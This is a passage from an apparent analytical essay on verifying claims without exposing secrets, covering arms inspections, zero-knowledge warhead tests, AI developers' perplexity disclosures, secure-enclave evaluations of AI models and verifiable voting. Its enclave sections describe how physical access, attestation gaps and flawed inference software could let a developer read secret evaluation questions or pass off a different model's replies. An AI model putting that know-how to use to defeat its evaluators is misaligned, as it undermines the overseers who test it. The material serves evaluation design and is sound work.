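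A narrow question could have helped Britain, but only with the right threshold. Proof that its stocks were below a generous limit would have shown little, since well-armed and badly armed countries could both have passed, but proof that they were below a very low limit would have revealed to France what the Admiralty wanted to hide. The choice of threshold would matter in the same way for an agreement that capped the computing power each state could use to train AI.

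The best evidence that narrower questions work comes from the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their land-based intermediate-range missiles. The Americans first proposed inspections at any missile-related site at any time, then realised they could not accept such inspections at their own factories. They later proposed continuous access to a single production site, with a sensor that would show whether a departing missile was banned without revealing the technical details of permitted ones. Both sides understood that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations, so the overseers lost some certainty by asking a narrower question.

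Besides the sensor, another reason for the agreement was that the Soviet leadership had concluded that its military opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence. This supports the sceptics' view that secrecy can be a pretext, though in this case the leaders recognised the pretext and could overrule the military.

Coe and Vaynman chose three varied settings, not a random sample of negotiations, so they show that the problem can block agreements but not how often it does. Their model also counts only the harm from what monitors learn beyond whether a state is arming. A perfect zero-knowledge proof would remove that harm, but not the harm the Admiralty feared.

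### Comparing warheads without measuring them

Nuclear disarmament researchers have worked carefully to narrow the question an inspector asks. An inspector may need to confirm that an object due for dismantling is a real warhead, but a detailed measurement would reveal its design. Earlier proposals passed the measurement through an electronic "information barrier" that removed the sensitive details. According to Physics World's *Nuclear inspection protocol inspired by game of marbles*, the inspector could use such a device to steal secrets, or the owner could use it to pass off a harmless object as a warhead. Glaser, Barak and Goldston add in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* that these devices are hard to certify.

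Their alternative never records the secret in readable form. It resembles a game with marbles. Alice has two cups with 37 marbles in each and wants to show Bob that the numbers are equal without revealing them. She privately puts 63 marbles in each of two buckets. Bob decides which cup to empty into which bucket, then counts the marbles in each bucket. Both contain 100, the total they agreed on beforehand, so Bob learns nothing about the 37.

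Suppose the cups contain 37 and 20 marbles. Alice could prepare buckets with 63 and 80, but she would pass only if Bob happened to pair each bucket with the cup she intended. Otherwise he would count 117 and 83. She would have a 1 in 2 chance of escaping detection in one round and 1 in 32 over five rounds.

For warheads, neutrons replace the marbles. The host shines them through the object onto an array of detectors, which would normally produce something like an X-ray image. In the method Glaser and Goldston (2015) describe, the host first secretly loads two arrays with the negative of the image that a reference warhead, or template, would make. The fewer neutrons a detector will receive, the higher its starting count. The inspector then chooses at random which array to use with the template and which with the object under test. If the two objects match, every detector ends with about the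 same total, so the inspector sees a blank image. Glaser and Goldston put the inspector's confidence at 50% after one round and 95% after five.

*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2014) calculates what would happen if somebody had removed material from the object. The method distinguished such objects well and revealed no information about a matching warhead. A failed test would reveal some information, because the detectors' image would not be blank where the objects differed. That gives the host another reason not to submit a fake, but it also means that an innocent mistake in loading the detectors could reveal part of the design.

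A blank image shows only that two objects are the same. If the host supplied a fake template and an identical fake to test, the image would also be blank, so the inspector needs some other reason to believe the template is a real warhead. The inspector could take it without warning from a missile on active duty, because a state that armed its missiles with fakes would have no deterrent, and then keep it under seal. Both sides would have to trust the selection and the seal, which the neutron test doesn't verify. Comparing an AI model with an audited copy has the same limit, since a match shows that the auditor's findings apply to the model but not that they are correct.

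### When silence becomes an answer

In the cases so far, the owner of a secret could protect it by refusing to answer. In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published an argument for why this can fail, through a process called unravelling.

Suppose developers' scores on a safety test are spread evenly between 0 and 100, and any developer can prove its score for free. Customers can't see the scores, so they assume a silent developer's score is about average for the silent group. If nobody disclosed, that average would be 50, so every developer above 50 would gain by proving its score. The average among the rest would then fall to 25, so those above 25 would disclose too, and then those above 12.5. In the end, only the developer with the lowest score has nothing to gain by disclosing, so customers can infer from its silence that it scored lowest.

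If proving a score has a cost, the process stops early. Suppose the cost to a developer is equivalent to losing 40 points. Developers scoring below 80 would then stay silent, and customers would credit them with 40. A developer scoring exactly 80 would gain 40 points by proving it, just enough to cover the cost. In general, developers do better to stay silent if their score is below twice the cost.

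Exposing the weights to an outside tester might be a drawback of this size. If a double-blind test reduced it to 5 points, only developers scoring below 10 would still prefer not to disclose their scores. The test would fully protect the weights, but most developers would publish their scores without any law requiring disclosure.

Letting a government prove compliance without exposing its other secrets can also prevent a dangerous mistake. Senior American officials took Iraq's refusal to let inspectors go everywhere as evidence that it was hiding weapons. The inference was wrong because full access would have exposed Saddam's security arrangements, so Iraq had reason to refuse even if it had no weapons. If Iraq had been able to prove its compliance without that exposure, a refusal would have been much stronger evidence of hidden weapons.

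Unravelling requires the audience to know that the silent party could prove its claim, and to agree on which answers are good. Strategic secrets often don't meet the second condition. A low computing total might reassure a regulator but alarm investors. Coe and Vaynman also point to research showing that a strong state may hide its strength because a rival that knew of it would prepare countermeasures. When strong and weak states both have reasons to stay silent, silence reveals little about a state's strength.

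Something like unravelling happened in late 2026, when OpenAI proposed that developers compare their progress by perplexity. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. A perplexity of 4 means that the model is, on average, as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing among four equally likely ones. Under the proposal, developers would agree on common limits and not pass each one until they could better understand and monitor their models. On 22 November, Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's own figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and accepted that this gave competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand".

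Other developers soon faced pressure to publish their own figures. On 30 November, Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, called on Anthropic, Google and others to do so, and said that Anthropic should explain any disagreement with the measure. Four days later, Anthropic's chief science officer did both in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He noted that developers rarely share such data and presented Anthropic's figures as a response in kind.

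The sequence fits the theory but does not confirm it. Kaplan may have published to be cooperative, or to argue against OpenAI's proposal with evidence. The theory also assumes that the audience can check what it hears, but neither company supplied cryptographic proof of its figures.

OpenAI's disclosure also shows how much people can infer from a few true numbers. From its data on 13 models, Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that the logarithm of perplexity had been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the previous few years. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a user of the forum LessWrong, combined the chart with public remarks to guess that OpenAI had fixed a two-year problem with its training and then produced its next major model within five or six months. A competitor with better information could make better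 guesses.

Faisal reports that a competitor, Kaplan, used the figures to compare three OpenAI models. Their scores were almost identical on log perplexity but rose from 127 to 149 on a broader index of ability. The improvement must therefore have come mostly from later training, which perplexity does not measure.

The damage was limited because the two companies happened to measure their models on different text and in different units. Outsiders can therefore compare the shapes of the curves but not their heights, and neither company learned from them which was ahead. A common test would have made the proposed limits easier to enforce, but it would also have revealed the ranking.

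### Remedies and their costs

A pass-or-fail threshold gives away less than an exact figure. OpenAI could have proved only that each model's perplexity stayed above an agreed limit, instead of publishing 13 figures. If the parties set the limit so that nearly every model passes, a pass reveals almost nothing to competitors, and only a failure is informative. However, the overseer can't see a developer approaching the limit, because every pass looks the same. A single threshold can also be based on the wrong measure. By Kaplan's figures, a perplexity limit could have blocked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 while allowing o3, which scored higher on the broader index.

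If the parties fix the questions in advance, the overseer cannot run the search that found the figure of 389. Ten evenly spaced thresholds divide the range from 0 to 1,023 into 11 bands, so the overseer would learn only that the total lay between about 372 and 465. But an overseer who got a suspicious answer could not follow it up until the parties agreed on new questions.

If a regulator asked for a proof only when it had heard rumours, competitors could infer from the request that something had happened. A fixed timetable avoids this, although a developer that knows the dates can prepare for them. Asking about the whole period since the last check reduces that problem. Repeated answers still reveal a trend. If a developer was below a limit in March and above it in June, anyone who sees the answers can tell roughly when it expanded.

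A cap on the number of questions limits overall disclosure, as a privacy budget does, but without the noise that would make a single developer's total useless. The cap has to cover all overseers together, because ten regulators who each asked one question and shared the answers could run the same search as one regulator with ten questions. Someone would have to keep a shared register of questions, and an overseer that had used up its share might have none left in an emergency. Confining the answers to a neutral monitor would reduce the need for a cap, but Coe and Vaynman warn that one side may doubt the monitor's impartiality or fear that the other has infiltrated it.

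None of these measures stops people from drawing conclusions when a developer refuses to answer. A law or treaty could require every developer to answer the same questions on the same day, so that nobody's choice to speak or stay silent revealed anything, but a developer with a bad answer could no longer keep it secret. Developers could instead agree to prove only the claims on a fixed list, but any developer that could prove something favorable beyond the list would have a reason to break the agreement.

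## Who must be trusted when evaluations run in secure enclaves

Once two parties have agreed which answers a developer will give, somebody's computer has to work them out. If the evaluator's questions are secret, the developer can't run the model itself and prove the result afterwards, because it would see the questions. The double-blind evaluations done so far have therefore used secure enclaves.

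Running an AI evaluation in a secure enclave still requires trust. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask and colleagues explain that the protection fails if the company that runs the machine colludes with the company that made the chip, so the evaluation's safety depends on who those companies are. It also depends on several other people, whose mistakes could do as much damage as collusion.

### From the chip maker's key to the evaluator's check

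Before an evaluator sends secret questions to a machine in a datacentre it has never visited, it needs evidence that the machine is a real enclave running the agreed program. Attestation provides this evidence through a chain of signatures and fingerprints.

The chain of trust starts in the factory, where the chip maker burns secret numbers into each processor. The processor derives a private signing key from them, and the maker publishes a certificate for the matching public key so that anyone can confirm that a signature came from a genuine chip. The evaluator has to trust the maker to guard its certification keys and to build chips that don't leak their secrets. If the maker fails at either, an attacker could sign a report for an enclave that doesn't exist, and the signature would look valid.

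When the enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt the enclave's memory. Each layer of software, from the firmware up to the evaluation program, takes a fingerprint of the next layer before handing over control. The chip signs these fingerprints along with a public key that the enclave has just generated. The evaluator uses that public key to set up an encrypted connection, so only this enclave can read its questions.

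The evaluator depends on the engineers who set up the system to make the fingerprints cover everything that can affect the program. The security firm Trail of Bits found gaps in a system Meta built to run AI features on WhatsApp messages inside enclaves. According to *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), the system loaded some settings after it had taken the fingerprint, so a malicious insider at Meta could have run other code in the enclave and users' phones would still have accepted the attestation. The auditors reported 28 problems, eight of them severe. Before launch, Meta fixed 16 completely and four partly, and left eight minor ones unfixed.

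A fingerprint is only a string of characters, so the evaluator also has to know which program it belongs to. The usual solution is a reproducible build, in which the developers publish the source code and anyone who compiles it gets an identical program with the same fingerprint. The evaluator then relies on whoever read the code to have noticed anything harmful. Not everyone who compiles the code has to be honest, because one person who gets a different fingerprint and publishes it can expose a substitution. Without a reproducible build, the evaluator learns that the enclave is running some fixed program but not which one.

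The lowest layers of software are closed source, so the evaluator has to trust the chip maker for these too. Trask and colleagues note that these layers are the same for every customer, so the machine's operator can't alter them to target one evaluator.

The evaluator then checks the report. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) describes this as confirming that the signature leads back to the chip maker's certificate, that the fingerprints match the expected ones, and that the report is fresh. To test freshness, the evaluator sends a random number and requires the report to include it. Meta's system originally had no such test, so an attacker who broke into one enclave once could have reused its old report indefinitely to impersonate it. An evaluator without the expertise to do these checks has to trust someone who has it.

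Even if every part of the chain can be trusted, the evaluator knows only which code is running, and that code could copy the questions to the developer. Both sides therefore want to read the code before they approve it. But the code that runs a commercial model is often a trade secret, and an evaluator may want to keep its methods secret too.

Trask and colleagues propose letting each side black out parts of its code while a tool checks that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list. Developers build models mostly from standard operations, such as adding and multiplying tables of numbers, which can't send data anywhere. An evaluator who trusts the list and the tool can therefore be confident that the hidden code won't leak the evaluation questions, even without knowing what that code does.

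### The pilots of 2024 and 2026

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes how OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute first tried an enclave evaluation with harmless material. They used GPT-2, an old model that anyone can download, in place of Anthropic's secret models, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset, in place of the institute's confidential questions. The enclave ran on an Nvidia H100 in Microsoft's cloud. Each side published a mock version of its material so that a researcher could write the test without seeing the real thing. Both sides then approved the code, and only the researcher who had proposed the test received the result. The procedure hid the weights and the questions but not the model's architecture.

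With everyone on a call, writing and approving the test took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Transferring the files, running the test and returning the result took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. Participants found the technical detail overwhelming and wanted something as simple as the padlock in a web browser. The pilot showed that the procedure worked, but it didn't show that anyone would trust it with a real secret. Outsiders could have run the test on GPT-2 themselves, so they didn't need the attestation to learn how the model did on these questions.

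The pilot that Google DeepMind announced in August 2026 used real secrets. Google supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a lightweight commercial model whose weights it doesn't release, and two organisations evaluated it. AVERI, a nonprofit institute that studies AI auditing, used prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the consortium MLCommons. MLCommons had kept these prompts in reserve, so no model had ever processed them. They covered chemical, biological and nuclear hazards, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own prompts to try to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore. The design hid the weights from both evaluators and hid the prompts and replies from Google. AVERI's staff decrypted the replies to the AILuminate prompts and judged them.

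Trask and colleagues published the design but not the scores, the number of prompts or the price, so readers can't tell how safe the model was or whether it did worse on questions it could not have seen before. Their figure of less than 5% extra computing comes from Nvidia, not from the pilot. The pilot again required mostly people's time, in this case for legal agreements and code review. AVERI and the Singapore institute say the procedure took place, and their word carries some weight because neither belongs to Google, but readers have no signed result to check. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes a public registry of signed results from enclaves to address this, and tests a prototype on Meta's Llama 3.1.

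The evaluators also had to trust Google more than the ideal design requires. Some of the code that ran the model used Google's own functions, and replacing them with open-source ones would have taken too much engineering. AVERI therefore accepted that it couldn't inspect all the code or check it against an approved list. The source code of the enclave's operating system is open, but outsiders can't reproduce the finished program exactly because Google's build process uses private signing keys. Google's services also signed and verified the attestation. Isaac and colleagues' announcement that Google could not see the evaluators' prompts is therefore true only if several parts of Google did their jobs honestly.

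Trask and colleagues acknowledge these weaknesses. They don't describe any check that the weights in the enclave were the ones that Google's customers use.

In the 2024 pilot, Microsoft owned the machine, AMD and Nvidia made the chips, and Microsoft and Nvidia ran the attestation services, so Anthropic controlled none of these. Although this pilot had no real secrets to protect, it divided trust among more independent companies than the pilot that did.

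In March 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) signed a research agreement with OpenMined to study evaluations in which the model, data or benchmark stays confidential. According to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026), the research will inform voluntary standards, including ones for measuring how AI affects workers' productivity. The agreement doesn't oblige any developer to take part, but a standard could specify who may verify an attestation. Barring the developer from doing so would have changed the Google pilot.

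### When the developer owns the machines

In 2025 researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server can defeat current enclaves. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes the latest attack as cheap, simple and effective against the newest protections from all three major chip makers. The researchers told SecurityWeek that the attack also breaks the attestation of Nvidia's AI processors. An evaluator must therefore worry about false results as well as stolen questions. Intel (2025) responded that its products are not meant to prevent physical attacks of this kind, and AMD took the same position.

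This may be tolerable for a business that rents a machine from a cloud company, because the cloud company guards its buildings and would lose far more from a scandal than it could gain from one customer's data. Schneier on Security explains that an enclave separates the party that runs the chip from the party that secures it and from the party that controls the data. When a developer hosts its own evaluation, it has physical access to the machine even though it is the party the enclave is supposed to keep out, and it has an obvious use for the evaluation questions.

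The risks are then very unequal. In the 2026 pilot, the weights stayed on Google's cloud, so Google risked only what the evaluators' code or the results might reveal. The evaluators, however, sent their questions to a machine that Google controlled. Using another company's cloud would have protected the questions better, but it would have put the weights within reach of that company's staff. Developers that rent their machines already run this risk, but it would be new for a developer with its own datacentres.

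Some protection has to come from physical security. Meta, for example, restricted which individual processors its WhatsApp system would accept, so that an attacker could not substitute one kept somewhere else. This doesn't protect against the owner of an approved processor. For a test that lasts a few hours, an evaluator could ask to inspect the server, seal it and have somebody watch it, much as arms inspectors do. These measures address physical attacks, which the chip makers say are not their responsibility.

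Rival states would need much more, because a government that hosted the machine could give its intelligence service unlimited time with the hardware.

### What happened to private inference

Several companies already use enclaves to sell what they call private inference, in which the provider runs the model but can't read customers' conversations with it. These services give outsiders more to check than the 2026 pilot did. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) explains that the customer receives an attestation and compares it with published fingerprints of the provider's open-source code. Public logs record the attestations and code changes, so an auditor can later find out what was running on a particular day.

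In November 2026, the security researcher HD Moore planted fake secrets in prompts to AI providers and watched for anyone who tried to use them. OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests to many providers, then disconnected three of them, apparently including Phala, a company that offers only private inference. Phala's breached server was running in a developer mode that bypassed its enclave's protection. Miller thinks the enclave would have stopped the attack if Phala had used it properly.

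At NEAR AI, another provider, the enclave worked as intended, but attackers used a flaw in the software inside it to run their own code. The company teemoon had reviewed every version of NEAR AI's software since July. It had warned in August that some control functions needed no password, but it missed the two other weaknesses that made the attack possible. Four volunteer reviews, one of them by Miller, also missed a flaw in the encryption of a third service, Venice. Miller knows of only one professional audit of the software that these providers use, and of no rewards for people who report its flaws.

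An evaluation is easier to protect than a public service because its enclave does one job and then shuts down. But the volunteers missed serious flaws in code they could read in full, and AVERI could not read all of Google's code. As a backstop, evaluators could borrow Moore's method and put a few invented facts in their questions. If a later model from the same developer could reproduce those facts, the questions had probably leaked. This would detect a leak only after the damage was done, and only if the developer had trained on the questions containing those facts, but it wouldn't depend on anyone's hardware.

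### Comparing the tools

Enclaves are popular despite these problems because the alternatives are slower or hide less.

| | Secure enclave | Secure multiparty computation | Zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must be trusted | The chip maker, whoever can touch the machine, and the people who wrote and reviewed the software | Enough participants not to collude, and the people who wrote and reviewed the software | The people who wrote and reviewed the proof software |
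| Cost for a large model | About 5–7% more time for ordinary use | Impractical for routine use | About 72 times the processor time with FlashProve |
| What stays hidden | The weights and the questions | The weights and the questions | The weights, but the developer sees the questions |

McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) give the enclave figure in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*. They write for Tinfoil, which sells enclave services, and their figure applies to a model that only answers questions. The enclave added 33% to the running time when the Brussels think tank Pour Demain used Tinfoil's system to run GLM-5.1, an open model with about 744 billion weights, and recorded the model's internal activity.

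This is because the enclave encrypts traffic between the main processor and the AI processors, while calculations on the AI processors run at nearly full speed. Normally the main processor can start all the steps for one token with a single instruction. The recording tools need it to issue each step separately, so far more messages cross the encrypted link. The tools are slow even without an enclave. In one test, a job that normally took 0.45 seconds took 1.57 seconds with the tools alone and 2.17 seconds with both the tools and the enclave. McCann-Sayles and Verma expect that better-designed tools could avoid some of this delay.

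Bicakci judged in April 2026 that multiparty computation, homomorphic encryption and zero-knowledge proofs were all too resource-intensive for large models. FlashProve has since shown otherwise for zero-knowledge proofs of short replies. Multiparty computation is the only one of the three tools in the table that hides both the weights and the questions without relying on a chip maker, but its network traffic still grows with the size of the model.

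### Whether trust shrank, spread or moved

Who must be trusted depends on what people are worried about. Most leaks of test questions may be accidents. Trask and colleagues cite research that found strong evidence of leaked benchmark data in about half of 31 models. When an evaluator uses a developer's ordinary interface, one badly configured log can put the evaluator's questions into the next training run, even if the developer promised to keep no records. In an enclave, the questions are readable only inside protected memory, so a leak requires a flaw in the enclave's software or a deliberate attack. For accidental leaks, even the Google pilot reduced the need for trust.

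To cheat deliberately, a developer that used an independent cloud company would need help from that company or from the chip maker, or a flaw that the reviewers had missed, so trust is spread among several parties. In the Google pilot, Google was the developer, the cloud company and the verifier of the attestation, so it might have been able to cheat without outside help. This would have taken much more effort than reading a log, and more employees would probably have had to know. The pilot therefore only slightly reduced how much the evaluators had to trust Google's honesty.

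Secure enclaves mostly changed whom the public has to trust. People who used to rely on Google's account of its own model can now rely partly on AVERI and the Singapore institute, but these evaluators relied in turn on Google, OpenMined, Intel and Nvidia. OpenMined lists Google among its early funders, so this group is less independent than it looks.

Adding zero-knowledge proofs could reduce the damage from a broken enclave. The developer would commit to its weights in advance, and the enclave would return each reply with a zero-knowledge proof that the committed weights produced it. The evaluator already has the questions, so it could check the proofs on its own computer. A developer that defeated the enclave could read the questions but could not pass off another model's replies as those of the committed one. The evaluator would depend on the chip maker only to keep its questions secret.

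## Verifiable voting and public trust in cryptographic proof

Checking a proof about a hidden AI model on one's own computer is new, but some voters have been able to check proofs about secret ballots since 2009. Elections involve the same conflict between secrecy and oversight, because nobody may learn how a particular person voted, yet the losing side needs good evidence that the count was right. Ordinary elections rely on observers who watch the ballot boxes and the counting. End-to-end verifiable elections add cryptographic evidence, so people who were not in the room can check the result too. The general public has been exposed to such evidence for longer in voting than in any other use.

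### From the encrypted ballot to the result

Designs differ, but Helios, a free internet voting system, follows the typical steps. The voter chooses a candidate, and her device encrypts the choice using the election's public key and a random number, so that two votes for the same candidate look different once encrypted.

The voter can't see what the device has encrypted, and a corrupted device might show her "yes" while encrypting "no". Before she casts the ballot, the device has to display a fingerprint of the encrypted ballot, which commits it to that encryption. She can then cast the ballot or challenge it. If she challenges it, the device reveals the random number it used to encrypt the ballot, and she uses other software to repeat the encryption and compare fingerprints. The challenged ballot is no longer secret, so she discards it and makes a new one. *Voter Perception of Cast-as-Intended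 Verifiability* calls this the verify-or-cast approach. The check works because the device can't predict which ballots voters will challenge. If corrupted devices changed 5% of ballots and voters challenged 100 at random, the chance of nobody noticing would be less than 1 in 100.

The encrypted ballots then go on a public list. Each voter keeps her ballot's fingerprint as a receipt and can look for it on the list, but the receipt doesn't reveal how she voted.

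Next comes the tally, which nobody has to open a single ballot to calculate. Suppose three people vote on a yes-or-no question. To keep the numbers small, all the arithmetic here keeps only the remainder after division by 23, whereas real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long. Three trustees hold the secret numbers 1, 2 and 3, which add up to 6. The public key is 2^6, or 64, which leaves a remainder of 18. To encrypt a vote v, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no, the device picks a random number r and publishes the pair

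(2^r, 18^r × 2^v)

| | Vote (secret) | r (secret) | First published number | Second published number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 1 | 3 | 8 | 3 |
| Voter 2 | 0 | 4 | 16 | 4 |
| Voter 3 | 1 | 7 | 13 | 12 |
| Product of the column | | | 8 | 6 |

Multiplying powers of 2 adds their exponents, so the pair in the bottom row encrypts the sum of the votes. Anyone can do this multiplication from the public list. Each trustee then raises the first number in that pair, 8, to the power of its own secret number. The results are 8, 18 and 6, whose product is 13. Doubling 13 twice gives 3 and then 6, the second number in the pair, so two people voted yes.

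Each trustee gives a zero-knowledge proof that it used its real secret number, and each voter gives one that her ballot contains a 0 or a 1. Without the second proof, a voter could encrypt 100 and cast a hundred votes. But the proofs don't stop the trustees from misusing their secret numbers. If all three colluded, they could decrypt any ballot on the list, so voters' secrecy depends on at least one of them refusing to collude.

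### Takoma Park, ElectionGuard and Estonia

In November 2009 Takoma Park, a city of about 17,000 people in Maryland, elected its mayor and council with a paper-based system called Scantegrity II. Carback, Chaum and colleagues, who built and ran the system, describe this in *Scantegrity II Municipal Election at Takoma Park* as the first binding government election to use end-to-end verification with a secret ballot.

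Voters filled in ovals with a special pen that revealed a random three-digit code in each one, and they could copy the codes and later look them up on a website. Before the election, four city officials acting as trustees published commitments that fixed how each ballot would be decoded. They then had to open half of the commitments for inspection. That day's closing stock prices determined which half, so nobody could have known in advance which ones would be checked and prepared only those honestly.

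A ballot could also have been printed with the wrong code beside a candidate's name. To check for this, an outside auditor picked about 50 ballots at random during the day, exposed every code on them and later confirmed that the codes matched the commitments. Two other auditors wrote their own software to check the tally and published it for anyone to use.

Of the 1,728 people who voted, only about 66 looked up their codes before the deadline for complaints. Carback and colleagues say this was enough to detect, with high probability, any fraud that changed the outcome. In the mayor's race, the winner had 1,000 votes and the runner-up 664, so a cheat would have had to switch at least 169 votes to change the result. If the 66 were a random sample of voters, the chance that none of them had a switched vote was about 1 in 1,000.

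The council races had less protection. In Ward 6 the winner had 138 votes to 61, and switching 39 would have changed the result. If the ward had its proportional share of the checkers, about eight people, the chance that all of them would have missed such fraud was about 1 in 6. The city also counted the paper ballots by hand, and officials certified that count.

Paper served the same purpose in later American trials. Microsoft released ElectionGuard, free software that adds encrypted ballots and public proofs to ordinary voting equipment. Fulton, Wisconsin, tried it in February 2020 but used paper ballots for the official count. Small pilots followed in Idaho and Maryland. These elections tested whether the cryptography would run, but nobody had to accept a result based on the cryptography alone.

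Estonia relies on it more heavily. In the local elections of October 2025, voters cast 270,818 of 594,117 votes online, or about 46%, according to Valimised.ee's *Local elections 2025* (2025). After voting on a computer, an Estonian can use a phone to retrieve the encrypted vote and see what it contains. In the first trial, in 2013, voters verified 4,696 votes, or 3.43% of those cast online, according to a presentation published by the Council of Europe. The share reached almost 10% in the 2024 European election, the highest so far, according to *I-voting* (2025) by RIA, the state authority that runs the servers.

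Even a small share of voters checking their votes gives some protection. If an attacker altered 50 votes at random, the chance that none of those voters would check is about 17% when 3.43% of voters verify and about 0.5% when 10% do. But an attacker who could guess which voters never check would face a much lower risk of detection. The phone check also shows only that the vote reached the collection server, not that officials later counted it. RIA lists six medium-level risks, including the need for a protocol that is easier to audit.

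### A lost key and a flawed proof

The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), a professional body for cryptographers, elects its leaders with Helios. In its 2025 election, three trustees each held part of the key, and decrypting the result required all three parts. One trustee lost his part, which IACR (2025) called "an honest but unfortunate human mistake". Nobody could recover the result, so the association cancelled the election and started another, which ran until 20 December.

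The association had required all three trustees so that no two could collude to read the votes. For the new election it chose a system in which any two are enough. If each trustee has a 1 in 50 chance of losing a key, requiring all three gives the election about a 6% chance of failing, while requiring only two reduces this to about 0.1%. But voters then have to trust that no two trustees will collude. Takoma Park's officials made the same choice in 2009, letting any two of the four trustees produce the result in case the others were ill or forgot their passwords.

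This failure was at least obvious, because Helios's public page showed that two trustees had submitted their parts and one had not, and nobody announced a false winner. Switzerland came close to a more dangerous failure in 2019. In Swiss Post's internet voting system, servers shuffled the encrypted ballots so that nobody could connect them with voters, and each server had to prove that it hadn't changed any. Sarah Jamie Lewis, Olivier Pereira and Vanessa Teague studied the published code and found that a server could choose the numbers behind its commitments to give itself a secret trapdoor. It could then open one commitment in two ways, replace votes and still produce a proof that passed every check.

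Swiss Post replied that only someone with control of its servers could exploit the flaw. This was true, but the proof was meant to remove the need to trust whoever controlled the servers. An ordinary voter running the checking software would have seen a valid proof. Only specialists with access to the code could discover that the proof could be worthless.

### Whether voters manage the checks

Kulyk, Volkamer and colleagues point out that verifiable voting depends on voters doing every check correctly. The Center for Civic Design's literature review *Innovation for accessible and secure voting* (2024) concludes that early explorations focused on the technology rather than the voter's experience.

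In 2014, researchers at Rice University tested Helios and two paper-based designs, Scantegrity II and Prêt à Voter, with ordinary users to see whether the systems' extra complexity made voting harder. *Usability of Voter Verifiable, End-to-end Voting Systems*, by Acemyan, Kortum and colleagues, found that it made voting much harder. Across the three systems, participants failed to cast a vote 42% of the time and failed to verify one 53% of the time, according to the same group's *From Error to Error*.

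Most of the mistakes had little to do with cryptography. With Helios, people encrypted their ballot but didn't log in afterwards to cast it. With the two paper systems, they usually forgot to scan the ballot. Failing to cast a vote was also the most common reason for failing to verify one. Among people who did cast a vote, about four in five managed to verify it. Acemyan, Kortum and Byrne think better design can probably remove these errors. The Rice team later tested a system called STAR-Vote and, in the title of its paper, described it as "empirically proven to be easy to use" (Acemyan, Kortum and colleagues, 2022, *Summative Usability Assessments of STAR-Vote*).

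Takoma Park's voters coped much better, perhaps because poll workers were there to point them to the scanner. Most of the 271 who filled in a survey found the system easy to use. But quite a few people leaving the building had not realised they could check their votes, despite explanations in the city newsletter, on posters, in the booth and on the ballot itself. Some said they had ignored the instructions because they already knew how to vote.

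A check can also create false alarms. One Takoma Park voter read a digit in his code as 0, but the website showed an 8. He complained, asked for clearer printing, and said a less trusting person would have taken the mismatch as proof that somebody had altered his vote. The auditors' checks made such tampering very unlikely, but he would have had to trust the auditors about that.

### Whether verification makes voters more confident

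Most of the Takoma Park voters surveyed agreed that being able to check their vote increased their confidence in the result. This evidence is encouraging but weak, because the survey had no comparison group of voters without that option and the researchers who ran it had designed the system. They also noticed that people who expressed strong confidence liked the idea of verification without understanding in detail why it worked.

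In Estonia, an average of nearly 70% of people trusted internet voting between 2005 and 2019, according to Solvak (2019) in *Online Elections*. Online voters couldn't verify their votes before 2013, and only a few per cent did so that year, so most of this trust can't have come from personal checks. Some of it could still come from knowing that others can check. ODIHR, the election-monitoring office of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, attributes the public's trust to the system's transparency.

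Researchers disagree about whether trust in the technology or trust in the state matters more to online voting in Estonia. In *Trust in government or in technology?*, Abdala, Plescia and colleagues used a survey and a preregistered experiment to show that trust in the technology mattered more when people chose between voting online and in person. Romanov, Duenas Cid and Leets compared the same two kinds of trust in *State versus Technology* and came to nearly the opposite conclusion. According to Kozminski University's summary of their results, *What drives internet voting*, trust in institutions best explained both confidence in online voting and its use, and most people can't assess the technical details for themselves.

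Knowledge may explain part of the difference. Romanov, Duenas Cid and Solvak (2025), in *I Know, Therefore, I Trust?*, analysed surveys of 1,153 Estonians after the 2021 local elections and 1,001 after the 2023 parliamentary election. Among people who knew a lot about the technology, confidence in their own knowledge was the decisive factor in whether they voted online. Trust in internet voting made people more likely to use it, however much they knew. The researchers left verification out of their model, partly because they couldn't tell whether people who verify their votes distrust the system or already trust it and want reassurance.

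None of the Estonian studies compared voters who could verify their votes with similar voters who could not. They measured what makes people willing to vote online, not what would persuade a suspicious loser to accept defeat.

### Checking without expertise

Germany's highest court took a strict view of who must be able to check an election. In the 2005 parliamentary election, about two million people could vote on electronic machines made by the Dutch company Nedap. The machines stored votes only electronically and printed only totals. A government institute had tested sample machines, but the interior ministry refused to publish the test reports, citing Nedap's company secrets. Two voters challenged the election.

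The German Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the Second Senate of 3 March 2009* (2009) held that using these voting machines was unconstitutional, though it let the election result stand. It required that citizens be able to check the essential steps of voting and counting "reliably and without special expert knowledge". The court reasoned that elections transfer power from the people, so monitoring them is also the people's task. It was also concerned that one software fault could affect every machine running the program, whereas large-scale fraud with paper ballots takes a lot of effort and is likely to be discovered.

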